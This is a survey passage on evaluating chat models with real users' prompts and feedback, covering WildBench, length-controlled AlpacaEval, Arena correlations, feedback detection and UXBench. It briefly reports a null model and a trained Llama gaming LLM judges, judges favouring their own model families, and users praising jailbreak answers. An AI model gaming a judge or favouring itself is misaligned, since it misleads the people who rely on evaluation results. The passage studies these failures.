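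Checklists made only a small difference to WildBench's agreement with Arena. Lin and colleagues report that removing them lowered the correlation for WB-Score, the first of the two scores below, from 0.925 to 0.905. Their main table gives 0.940 for what appears to be the same score with checklists. The gap of 0.015 between the two figures with checklists is almost as large as the reported benefit of 0.020.

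### How WildBench scores a model

WB-Score grades one answer at a time. GPT-4 Turbo goes through the checklist, describes the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and gives it a grade $S$ from 1 to 10. A 5 is borderline acceptable, so the formula moves that grade to zero and doubles the distance from it:

$$S' = 2(S - 5)$$

A grade of 8 becomes 6, and a grade of 3 becomes −4. WB-Score is the average of $S'$ over all tasks. The leaderboard seems to multiply this average by ten, since GPT-4o scored 65.3 in 2024, which corresponds to an average grade of about 8.3. Gemma-2B, a very small model, scored 6.2, which corresponds to an average grade of 5.3. The rescaling doesn't change the order of the models, but it makes the gaps look larger.

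WB-Reward compares the model with an opponent. The model gets 1 point if its answer is much better, 0.5 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if it is slightly worse and −1 if it is much worse. A length penalty then turns a slight win or loss into a tie if the winning answer is more than $K$ characters longer. Here are five invented verdicts with $K$ set to 500:

| Verdict on the tested model | Length compared with opponent | Points before penalty | Points after penalty |
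|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 1,200 characters longer | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly better | 800 longer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slightly better | 200 longer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tie | 50 shorter | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly worse | 300 shorter | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Average** | | **0.30** | **0.20** |

The penalty changes only the second verdict. The first answer is even longer, but a strong win keeps its full value.

WildBench repeats this against three opponents, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat, and averages the results. If the model above scored 0.20 against Haiku, −0.10 against GPT-4 Turbo and 0.50 against Llama, its final WB-Reward would be 0.20, which the leaderboard multiplies by 100 and shows as 20. A weak opponent helps to separate weak models, and a strong one helps to separate models near the top.

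Lin and colleagues tried several values of $K$ and preferred 500. The choice barely affected agreement with Arena. Across 14 models, the correlation was 0.976 with the penalty and 0.973 without it.

### AlpacaEval and the length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval handles length in a more elaborate way. Most of its 805 instructions are short and come from existing datasets, and some were written by models. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers, and a judge based on the same model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The plain win rate is the average of these probabilities.

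That win rate was easy to inflate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) gave the baseline model different instructions and compared its answers with its own standard ones. Its win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

To correct for this, they fit a formula to the judge's preferences for each model:

$$P(\text{model wins on prompt } x) = \sigma\left(a + b\tanh\frac{d_x}{s} + c\,g_x\right)$$

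- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in the DPO formula.
- $a$ is the model's general strength compared with the baseline.
- $d_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the typical size of such differences. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so an answer that is already far longer gains little from growing further.
- $b$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
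- $g_x$ describes how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and $c$ how much that matters for this model.

The length-controlled win rate is the average probability of winning when $d_x$ is set to zero for every prompt. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose, leaving aside the prompt term, that $a$ is −0.2, $b$ is 0.9 and the model's answers are longer by $s$. Since $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76, the formula gives a 62% chance of winning with the extra length and 45% without it.

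In the test with different instructions, length control narrowed the baseline model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. But a developer could exploit length control by shortening a model's answers to prompts it handles badly, so that the formula would attribute the losses to length and raise the score. Dubois and colleagues limit the size of $b$ to make this harder.

Length control cannot correct a poor choice of prompts. In 2024, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with a preference method called SimPO scored 44.7% on AlpacaEval after length control, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 34.4%. The larger model ranked higher on both WildBench scores. Lin and colleagues attribute AlpacaEval's result to its task selection as well as its judging instructions.

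### URS: asking people what they used a model for

Chat logs cover only the people who used a particular service. For *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) instead asked people to submit their own conversations. The resulting User Reported Scenarios (URS) dataset contains 1,846 cases (1,014 in English and 832 in Chinese) from 712 participants in 23 countries.

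The questionnaire ran in February 2024 and asked each participant for five to ten real cases. Participants named the service, supplied the whole conversation and said what they had wanted from it. The largest groups were factual questions (573 cases) and professional problems (528). About a third of the cases were requests for advice, creative ideas or leisure, which seldom have one correct answer.

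Wang and colleagues kept the first valid question from each conversation and tested ten services on these questions. GPT-4 graded each answer on five criteria chosen for the user's purpose, so it judged factual questions and requests for ideas by different standards. It was also given a reference answer that counted as 8 out of 10.

This method covers 15 services and records the purpose in the user's own words or as a category the user chose. Its weakness is that people may forget routine requests or leave out embarrassing ones, which a log would have kept.

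### Do the scores match human votes?

The makers of these benchmarks usually compare their results with Arena's ranking. The Pearson correlation, one common measure, is 1 when two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Lin and colleagues report 0.98 for WB-Reward and 0.95 for WB-Score, but these figures cover only the top six of the 14 models for which they had every score:

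| Benchmark in 2024 | Correlation with Arena, top 6 models | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 0.909 | 0.925 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| AlpacaEval, plain | 0.865 | 0.952 |

WB-Score has a higher correlation than AlpacaEval for the top six models and a slightly lower one for all 14. Lin and colleagues focus on the top models because new models will compete with them. But with only six models, a standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.98 would run from about 0.82 to nearly 1, so the data cannot show that WB-Reward was better than Arena-Hard.

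Dubois and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models. Controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, but even with 38 models the evidence for an improvement was borderline (p = 0.07). Wang and colleagues report Pearson correlations for URS of 0.95 with users' satisfaction and 0.94 with people's choices between pairs of answers.

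A high correlation across models of very different strength is weak evidence that a benchmark ranks close models correctly. Suppose six models have Arena scores of 900, 1000, 1100, 1200, 1210 and 1220, and a benchmark gives them 20, 30, 40, 52, 51 and 50. The benchmark ranks the best three models in reverse order, yet the Pearson correlation is 0.995 because the large gaps between the weaker models dominate the calculation.

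WB-Score and WB-Reward both correlate strongly with Arena, but in WildBench's own results they rank Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B in opposite orders. Opus led by 19 points on Arena and by 63.1 to 60.4 on WB-Score, while Llama led slightly on WB-Reward, by 21 to 20.1.

LMSYS proposed two measures that deal with this problem better. Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap, meaning the benchmark can tell the two models apart. Agreement is an average over the pairs that Arena can separate. Each pair counts as 1 if the benchmark confidently ranks the same model higher as Arena does, −1 if it confidently ranks the other model higher, and 0 if it can't separate them.

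Arena-Hard v0.1 had a separability of 87.4% and an agreement of 89.1% on 20 models. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and Arena could separate about 163 of them, so the benchmark ranked about 145 more of those pairs correctly than incorrectly. The 89.1% is this net score over pairs of models, not the share of prompts on which the judge agreed with voters. Length-controlled AlpacaEval came fairly close, with a separability of 83.2% and an agreement of 81.2%.

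MT-bench, which has only 80 handwritten questions, ranked models in broadly the same order as Arena, with a Spearman correlation of 91.3%. But its separability was 22.6% and its agreement was 26.1%, so it could not distinguish most pairs of models.

### What can go wrong with the judge?

Judge models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Arena-Hard shows each pair in both orders and AlpacaEval randomises the order. They also favour longer answers. When LMSYS told GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain everything in detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 23.2 to 29.9 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and from 28.0 to 40.8 with Claude 3 Opus. Telling it to be "chatty" also made its answers longer but added less than a point with either judge, so the detailed answers may have scored higher because they were more useful.

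A judge may also favour models from its own family. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, its own score rose from 60.4 to 71.8 and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 46.8 to 63.6. Two unrelated open models, Yi-34B and Starling-7B, gained even more, from about 23 to about 45. LMSYS found that Claude less often called an answer much better or worse, which pulls scores towards 50. This could explain some of the open models' gains, but not why Opus's score rose further above 50. Some favouritism seems likely, although Claude still ranked a GPT-4 Turbo model above itself.

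Changing the judge also lowered Arena-Hard's agreement with Arena from 89.1% to 66.7%. On WildBench, by contrast, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large produced very similar rankings as judges, and they recommend using one judge to save money. Their checklists may have made the judges agree more, but they did not test this.

Judges are inconsistent too. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts three times. She used a fixed version of the judge and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. On average, 21.2% of prompts still changed between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. Changes in both directions mostly cancelled out, so the overall scores stayed close, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Under Arena-Hard's official scoring, the same answers ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th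 among 28 models.

Yorke deliberately chose two models with nearly equal scores, so this rate is probably higher than usual. Most changes involved ties, and the winner switched from one model to the other on only 2% of prompts. The result still matters for training data, because developers use each verdict as the label on a preference pair and can't rely on errors cancelling out.

Changing the instructions or the judge causes further disagreement. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first, the overall score moved by only half a point, but 26.9% of prompts had a different outcome. In an earlier test, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by 0.2 points and changed 38.3% of outcomes. Asking GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning made it more consistent, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a second run. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the verdicts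 gave less information about which answer was better. Yorke had almost no verified answers to compare with, so her experiment cannot show which setup was most accurate.

A model can also score well without giving useful answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a "null model", which gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on another judge's scores came close to the top of Arena-Hard v2.0's creative writing section by misleading the judge. Corrections for order and length don't stop this, so someone has to read a sample of the answers, especially when a small model gets a surprisingly high score.

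### What does filtering for hard prompts remove?

Strong and weak models often answer easy prompts equally well, so these prompts add cost and noise without helping to rank models. Removing them makes a benchmark more efficient, but the score no longer measures how well a model performs in ordinary use.

Arena-Hard would probably give the landlord letter points for being specific and practical, but few for complexity or technical accuracy. Its topic would be unlikely to average 6 out of 7. One participant in the URS study wrote "Tell me what bitcoin is", which WildBench would discard as too short. People often make requests like these, and a model can handle them badly by writing too much or getting the tone wrong.

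Filtering also exaggerates the differences between models. In Arena's data, GPT-4 was far ahead of an older Llama model on game programming but almost level with it on film recommendations. A benchmark that keeps mostly prompts like the programming ones will show a large gap, even if most users would hardly notice one.

WildBench preserves more of the original variety because it drops only tasks that all three models rated easy and then restores the mix of categories. But the models rated difficulty by the knowledge and reasoning a task required. A request for something like a message of condolence to a colleague can need little of either and still be hard to get right.

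### What happens when the prompts become public?

Arena-Hard's prompts are public, so they can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. The prompts have no answer key to memorise, but a developer can train a model on answers that the judge rates highly and raise its score without improving it elsewhere. Training on similar prompts may be enough to have this effect. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on other Arena data roughly doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard and did little for other tasks.

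LMSYS planned to replace the prompts often. Version 2.0 replaced them, but researchers were using that version by September 2025 and Yorke was still using it in October 2026, so developers had more than a year to train on it.

To try to prevent leaks, Lin and colleagues arranged with the WildChat team to keep the conversations they had sampled out of the public WildChat dataset. This protects against developers unknowingly training on test tasks when they use WildChat. It offers less protection once testing begins, because evaluating a company's model through its online service requires sending that company every prompt.

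## How is feedback found in conversations where nobody was asked for it?

People rarely press the rating buttons. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with an AI assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. They found 65 clicks on the dislike button, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Complaints are hard to tell from ordinary conversation, but even if only a tenth of those repeated and rephrased requests were real complaints, they would outnumber the dislikes by more than 20 to 1.

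### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback in users' messages into four negative kinds and one positive kind. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, for a total of 101 cases. The table gives a made-up example of each kind, in reply to the long letter about the broken heating.

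| Kind | What the user does | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks again, as if starting over | "Write my landlord a short, friendly note about the heating." | 37 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have covered | "Am I really allowed to withhold rent?" | 24 |
| Make aware with correction | Says what is wrong and how to fix it | "Too long. Three sentences, please." | 18 |
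| Make aware without correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's not right." | 13 |
| Positive feedback | Thanks or praises the model | "Perfect, thanks!" | 9 |

Complaints outnumber praise ten to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is because users may get a better answer by correcting the model but gain nothing by thanking it.

People do not always agree on what counts as feedback. A second annotator labelled 68 of the conversations, and the two annotators' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For example, if two people agree on 85% of cases and would agree on 57% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.65.

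### Asking a model to find it

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, to search the whole collection. They gave it the five definitions and asked it to quote any feedback in each conversation and name the kind. A script then removed quotations that did not appear in the user's messages.

When the researchers removed the definitions and asked only for signs of satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched the hand labels. It often picked the user's opening request, which came before there was any answer to judge.

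Given the definitions, Mixtral marked 134 cases of feedback in the hand-labelled conversations, and 58 of them were correct, a precision of 43%. Its recall, the share of all real cases it found, was about 58%. It marked the right words and also named the right kind of feedback in only 38 cases.

Some of the mistakes are debatable. One user asked a model how it worked, got a general answer, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified this as a request for clarification, while the annotator considered it a new question. The method produced 173,859 pieces of feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M. If its precision was the same there, a careful reader would accept about 75,000 of them.

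Liu and colleagues tested detection more strictly by labelling every follow-up in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Where two of them labelled the same conversations independently, their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the exact kind. They compared the earlier prompt with a new one that included worked examples, using GPT-4o-mini for both. In the "sparse" test, the model saw one exchange and a follow-up already known to contain feedback. In the "dense" test, it had to label every follow-up in a full conversation.

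| Test | Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Earlier | 84.2% | 44.9% |
| Sparse | New | 100% | 69.2% |
| Dense | Earlier | 76.0% | 27.0% |
| Dense | New | 61.1% | 35.9% |

The dense test is closer to real use because a company does not know in advance which messages contain feedback. On this test, the new prompt missed almost two-thirds of the feedback, and about four in ten of its detections were wrong.

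The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because the published error rates imply that 67% of the dense cases contained feedback in the test of the new prompt but 84% in the test of the earlier one, even though both tests used the same conversations. Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini are old and fairly small, and current models probably do better. But no detector can match everyone's labels when people disagree about them.

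### Learning the signs from thumbs

Microsoft developed another method, SPUR, for its Copilot assistant. Instead of starting from a researcher's categories, it starts from conversations in which the user clicked a thumb. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations with a thumbs up and lists up to three ways in which each user showed satisfaction. It does the same for dissatisfaction in conversations with a thumbs down.
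2. GPT-4 condenses these reasons into two rubrics of ten items each. It works through the reasons in batches of 100 and carries the current rubric into the next batch.
3. For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides which of the 20 items apply and scores each of those from 1 to 10 for its likely effect on the user's satisfaction. The other items get 0.

The final score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction, so it can range from −100 to 100. Suppose a user thanks the assistant (8 points), asks a curious follow-up question (5) and points out an error that the assistant ignores (6). The score is 8 + 5 − 6 = 7. SPUR has no neutral category, so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), which used it as a baseline, had to treat scores close to zero as neutral.

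Lin, Neville and colleagues learned the Copilot rubrics from about 400 conversations and tested how well the scores predicted other users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. SPUR reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 75.4. GPT-4 without rubrics scored 68.3, and a simple statistical model based on embeddings scored 73.3. SPUR was only slightly more accurate than the simple model on Copilot, so its main benefit there was explaining each score. Its lead over that model was much larger on three smaller datasets of booking and recommendation chats. These datasets needed their own rubrics, which raised F1 by 9% to 21% compared with reusing Copilot's.

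*WildFeedback* (2024) applies satisfaction rubrics to WildChat and reports that GPT-4 detected satisfaction with 91.7% accuracy, but with precision and recall of only about 73%. These figures imply that about 15% of the cases showed satisfaction, so a detector that never detected satisfaction would have been about 85% accurate.

Microsoft also trained two inexpensive classifiers to reproduce GPT-4's labels for gratitude and negative feedback, and ran them on a week of Copilot conversations. Lin, Neville and colleagues found that users gave more of their praise through thumbs ratings and more of their criticism in words, so a company that counts only thumbs ratings will overestimate how happy its users are.

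### Rules based on timing and wording

Tencent's first pass uses rules, without a language model. It finds complaints and dismissals by matching a fixed list of phrases, and repeated or rephrased requests by measuring how similar their wording is. A language model then checks the matches. Hong and colleagues do not report how many of the matches are correct, and similar wording can easily produce false ones. For example, someone who asks for tomorrow's weather in Beijing and then in Shanghai has sent two nearly identical requests without complaining about anything.

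Another rule looks for users who reply too quickly to have read the answer. It marks an answer as "skimmed" when both of these conditions hold:

$$\frac{\text{seconds until the next message}}{\text{characters in the answer}} < 0.15 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{seconds until the next message} < 30$$

Suppose the assistant writes 120 characters and the user replies after 12 seconds. That is 0.10 seconds per character, so the answer counts as skimmed under the rule. If the user replied after 20 seconds, or 0.17 seconds per character, the rule would not apply.

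For answers longer than 200 characters, the first condition allows more than 30 seconds, so only the second matters. Answers in UXBench average roughly 750 to 840 characters, so for a typical answer the rule depends only on whether the user replied within 30 seconds. A user who found what they needed in the first line could also reply that quickly.

Hong and colleagues set the thresholds by studying quick replies that came before a click on dislike. They avoid treating shares as approval, because people sometimes share bad answers to complain about them. They also gave three customer-service professionals sets of 50 cases, half with good feedback and half with bad, and asked them to guess each user's feedback from the text. The professionals were right 66% to 74% of the time, so even experienced readers often can't tell how a user reacted to an answer.

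Behaviour outside the text may help reveal users' preferences. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used mouse movements and webcam recordings of gaze from 59 paid workers as they read models' answers. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Few ordinary users would agree to webcam tracking while they chat, but websites can record mouse movements much more easily.

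### How much feedback is in WildChat?

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's messages into broader groups than the five above. The last column leaves out opening requests, which cannot contain feedback.

| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% | – |
| New request | 40.40% | 55% |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% | 36% |
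| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% | 7% |
| Praise | 1.25% | 2% |

After the fifth turn, re-attempts with feedback make up 83% of messages. This may partly reflect how GPT-4o sorted the messages. Its instructions contained the opening request and the later message, but not the answer in between. In a long conversation about one task, almost every message looks like another attempt at the opening request, even if the user is satisfied with the answers and building on them.

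In one published example, a user inventing a fictional world asked what wearing a hood signified there, got a long answer, and then asked how different social classes would see it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback because it shows what the first answer could have included. But a user who liked the answer and wanted more could equally have asked it.

### The same behaviour, opposite labels

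The methods disagree about what such messages mean. *BoRP* (2026), a method for evaluating models, includes a five-point scale for how well a user accepted an answer. Here is how it compares with the taxonomy of Don-Yehiya and colleagues and the SPUR rubrics for Copilot:

| What the user does | Taxonomy | SPUR | BoRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politely corrects a mistake | Negative | Satisfied | 4 out of 5 if the user clearly approves in the end |
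| Asks a related question | Negative if the answer should have covered it | Satisfied | 4 out of 5 |
| Jumps to another topic | No feedback | Dissatisfied | 3 out of 5 |

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. The taxonomy is about the last answer, while SPUR and BoRP are meant to measure how the user felt about the conversation. A user can correct one bad answer and still like the assistant. This matters for training because the same correction could count for or against an answer depending on the method.

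### What does a complaint mean?

Even when a detector is right that a user is unhappy, the answer may not be at fault, because sometimes the user has changed their mind. One WildChat user asked for "a 2000 word essay" and then objected, "i said 2000 + word", though they had not. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested models on messages that conflict with the user's own earlier requirements. The models usually followed the newest message without noticing the conflict, and when asked to classify such messages, they often labeled them normal dialogue. SPUR can make the opposite mistake, because the rubric it learned for a booking chatbot lists an unexplained change of mind as a sign of dissatisfaction.

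A vague first request can also cause a complaint. Liu and colleagues scored prompts on the seven criteria that Arena-Hard uses, including specificity. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 22% of the prompts that led to complaints were specific, compared with 31% of random prompts. In WildChat, both figures were 24%. Vague requests may explain some of the complaints in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but probably not those in WildChat.

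Other complaints reflect personal taste. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model should not learn to give everyone vegan recipes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to select the complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which kept 47.9% of them. A person who reviewed 165 of these classifications agreed with 86%.

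The same paper argues that the remaining complaints are very useful, whereas Liu and colleagues consider such feedback noisy. When a large model revised answers from real conversations, it fixed the user's problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. These results are uncertain because a judge model decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and it agreed poorly with a human annotator (kappa of 0.24). In a cleaner test, the researchers planted errors in good answers, and the judge agreed well with the annotator (0.81). Feedback that explained how to fix the error raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%. So a complaint can help a model fix an answer, at least when the complaint is accurate and specific.

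### What does praise mean?

Users sometimes praise a model for doing something harmful. Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to rate the toxicity of 6,000 user messages from the two collections. Messages whose answers drew praise were rated slightly more toxic than random ones. The researchers read some of these messages and found users praising models for answering requests that the models should have refused.

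Prompts that led to praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M met 18% of the seven quality criteria on average, compared with 31% for random prompts. Many came from people who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and used praise to encourage it to go further. But in WildChat, praised prompts scored slightly higher than random ones, mainly because more than half were creative, compared with about a quarter of random prompts.

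The size of these differences is uncertain because an automatic detector chose the messages. In the dense test, only about a quarter of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. But the danger for training does not depend on the exact size, because a model trained to repeat every answer that users thanked the model for would also learn from the harmful ones.

Refusals explain few complaints. They made up less than 3% of answers in both collections and were about equally common before complaints, before praise and in random conversations.

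### What does silence mean?

Most users say nothing about an answer, and they may have opposite reasons. Jin and colleagues suggest that praise is rare because people often leave once they have what they need. But people also leave when they give up. Hong and colleagues looked at 2,000 complaints to Tencent's assistant and found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint. They don't report how many ended after a good reply, so we can't tell from this figure how much the poor replies drove people away, but unhappy users can leave without another word.

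When users carry on without complaining, that does not show that they approved of the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an older study of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, in which annotators found 48 errors by the chatbot but only 11 cases of feedback from users. Users may have missed the other errors or not thought them worth mentioning. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore leave silence out of their taxonomy. Silence is informative only if somebody already knows that the answer was wrong, and in that case the user's reaction isn't needed to judge the answer.

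## Can users' own feedback serve as the standard for judging models?

Arena-Hard and WildBench use real prompts, but a judge model decides what counts as a good answer. Two benchmarks from 2026 take both the prompts and the standard for a good answer from users. UXBench starts from likes and dislikes on a Chinese AI assistant, and ExpectBench turns users' follow-up messages into scoring criteria.

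User feedback is a good test of judge models, because a judge's prediction can be checked against the user's actual reaction. It is a much less reliable way to rank models by new answers, because the user reacted to a different answer and somebody has to guess what they would have thought of the new one.

### UXBench's three tasks

Hong and colleagues built UXBench from conversations with Tencent's assistant Yuanbao. The users had joined a programme that let the company use their logs for research. The 7,400 cases form three tasks:

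- **UX Judge:** a model reads a conversation and predicts whether the user liked or disliked the answer. There are 1,000 cases of each.
- **UX Eval:** a model writes a new answer to a prompt whose first answer the user disliked. There are 4,900 of these prompts.
- **UX Recovery:** a model writes the next reply after a user has complained. There are 500 cases.

The selection began with 38,331 disliked and 33,253 liked conversations, which a first pass cut to about 48,600. Software then removed duplicates and poor-quality cases, one language model inferred a reason for each user's reaction, and another scored each case on five scales. A final check of everything left the 7,400. This procedure probably favours reactions that a language model can explain, so a dislike based on something the user knew but never typed would be more likely to drop out.

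Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the reasons for the 1,000 dislikes in UX Judge, and people checked the categories. About 34% of the disliked answers were too long or repetitive, 25% left part of the task undone, and 11% contained a factual error.

### Can a model tell what users liked?

Hong and colleagues tested 26 models released up to spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The results therefore predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

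The best of the 26 judges predicted users' reactions correctly in 75.3% of cases, and all 26 predicted likes too often. Hong and colleagues report that the judges' accuracy was 27 to 88 percentage points higher on liked answers than on disliked ones. Even the best judge must therefore have missed at least 38% of the dislikes. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recognised 98% of the liked answers but only 20% of the disliked ones, so it came close to predicting a like for every answer.

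The three customer-service professionals who tried 50 cases each were no more accurate overall than the models, but they caught 72% to 76% of the disliked answers, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the models' leniency. Extra reasoning reduced this leniency somewhat, raising Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on disliked answers from 50.3% to 61.5%. Asking the judge to work out what kind of person the user was before giving a verdict also helped, by an average of 4.5 points across five models.

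*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (March 2026) found a similar weakness in a study of personalised research reports. Four judge models had to pick out the outputs that users disliked, each mixed with two that the same user liked. Although the judges had access to the same material as the users, plus six examples, they did no better than a rule that always predicts "liked".

### Would a finer scale help?

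Many benchmarks grade answers on a scale or with a rubric, which splits quality into several dimensions, so Hong and colleagues compared these methods with a plain choice between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. With scales of four to seven points, the judges identified 43% to 59% of the answers that users disliked. With rubrics from three existing benchmarks, they identified 20% to 42%. Neither method matched users' reactions better than the plain choice.

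The poor result for rubrics is a useful warning that an answer can do well on every item and still annoy the person who asked. But the comparison favours the binary question, because users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback is also binary. With a rubric, somebody has to decide whether a score of 3 out of 5 counts as a like, and the accuracy depends on that decision. Hong and colleagues agree that users' experience is not really binary, but they prefer the binary question because it matches the data without a cut-off.

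### A reward model trained on thumbs

To score new answers, Hong and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts from a conversation whether the user would be satisfied. They fine-tuned Tencent's Hunyuan-3 on 8,547 liked and 8,559 disliked answers from May 2026. The test conversations date from January to March, so the two sets do not overlap. No language model filtered the training data, so Tencent could repeat the process cheaply with new feedback.

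The reward model reached 77.2% on UX Judge, compared with 75.3% for the best untrained model. With 2,000 cases, each figure has a margin of error of almost 2 points, so the lead is small. The reward model also identified more of the disliked answers than any of the 26 models, which matters more for a scorer. In the other two tasks, a model's score is the share of its answers that the reward model classifies as good.

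### The ranking depends on the judge

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on UX Eval, with 57.1% of its answers rated good. Hong and colleagues also had other models judge the answers. The table shows nine of the models that all three judges scored.

| Model | Trained reward model | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% | 41.5% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 43.7% | 80.6% |
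| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.7% | 42.8% | 83.6% |
| Hunyuan 3 | 48.8% | 37.7% | 78.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 48.7% | 43.7% | 85.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5% | 44.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.2% | 68.8% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 33.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.8% | 78.3% | 84.5% |

The reward model ranks GPT-5.2 last, but GPT-5.2 ranks itself first. In direct comparisons, GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-5.1's answer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 81% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred its own answer 84% of the time, so they can't both be right. Gemini's preference for its own answers may be partly justified, because Claude Opus 4.7 also chose Gemini's answers over its own in 74% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 rated all Claude models low, preferring their answers in only 11% to 41% of comparisons.

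Hong and colleagues conclude that general-purpose judges favour models from their own families and that a scorer trained on feedback is needed. But their scorer, a reward model that is itself a Hunyuan model, may have the same bias. In the table, Hunyuan 3 ranks fourth under the reward model and second to last under both other judges. We can't tell from these scores whether Yuanbao's users like Hunyuan's style or the reward model favours its own family.

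Newer models did somewhat better. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between release date and score was 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.85. Without the lightweight models, it was 0.48 and no longer statistically significant. UXBench rankings correlated only weakly (0.31) with rankings of general capability. Hong and colleagues think developers are improving models in ways that users hardly notice. But a noisy or biased scorer would also weaken both correlations, and these data don't show which explanation is right.

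### Replying to a complaint

Scores on UX Recovery were far lower. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 12.8% of its replies rated good. Asking models to reason step by step helped, but the best result stayed below 18%.

Hong and colleagues sorted the replies by strategy. About 46% apologised and 29% agreed with the user, while only 3.6% went straight to the correction. One of the direct replies gave the normal weight range for an 11-year-old girl. Replies in the other groups may also have fixed the problem. For example, one in the apology group says sorry for rambling and then promises the direct answer.

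### Is the reward model a good stand-in for users?

A scorer that is wrong in 23% of cases can still rank models correctly if its errors are random. If it misjudges 23% of both good and bad answers, a model with 70% good answers would score 61%, and a model with 30% good answers would score 39%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to about 22, but their order stays the same.

Under the same assumption, a model that never wrote a good reply would still score 23%. But the best recovery score is 12.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, scored 1.8%. The reward model's errors on recovery replies must therefore follow a different pattern from the one assumed, so its accuracy on UX Judge doesn't reliably show how well it scores those replies.

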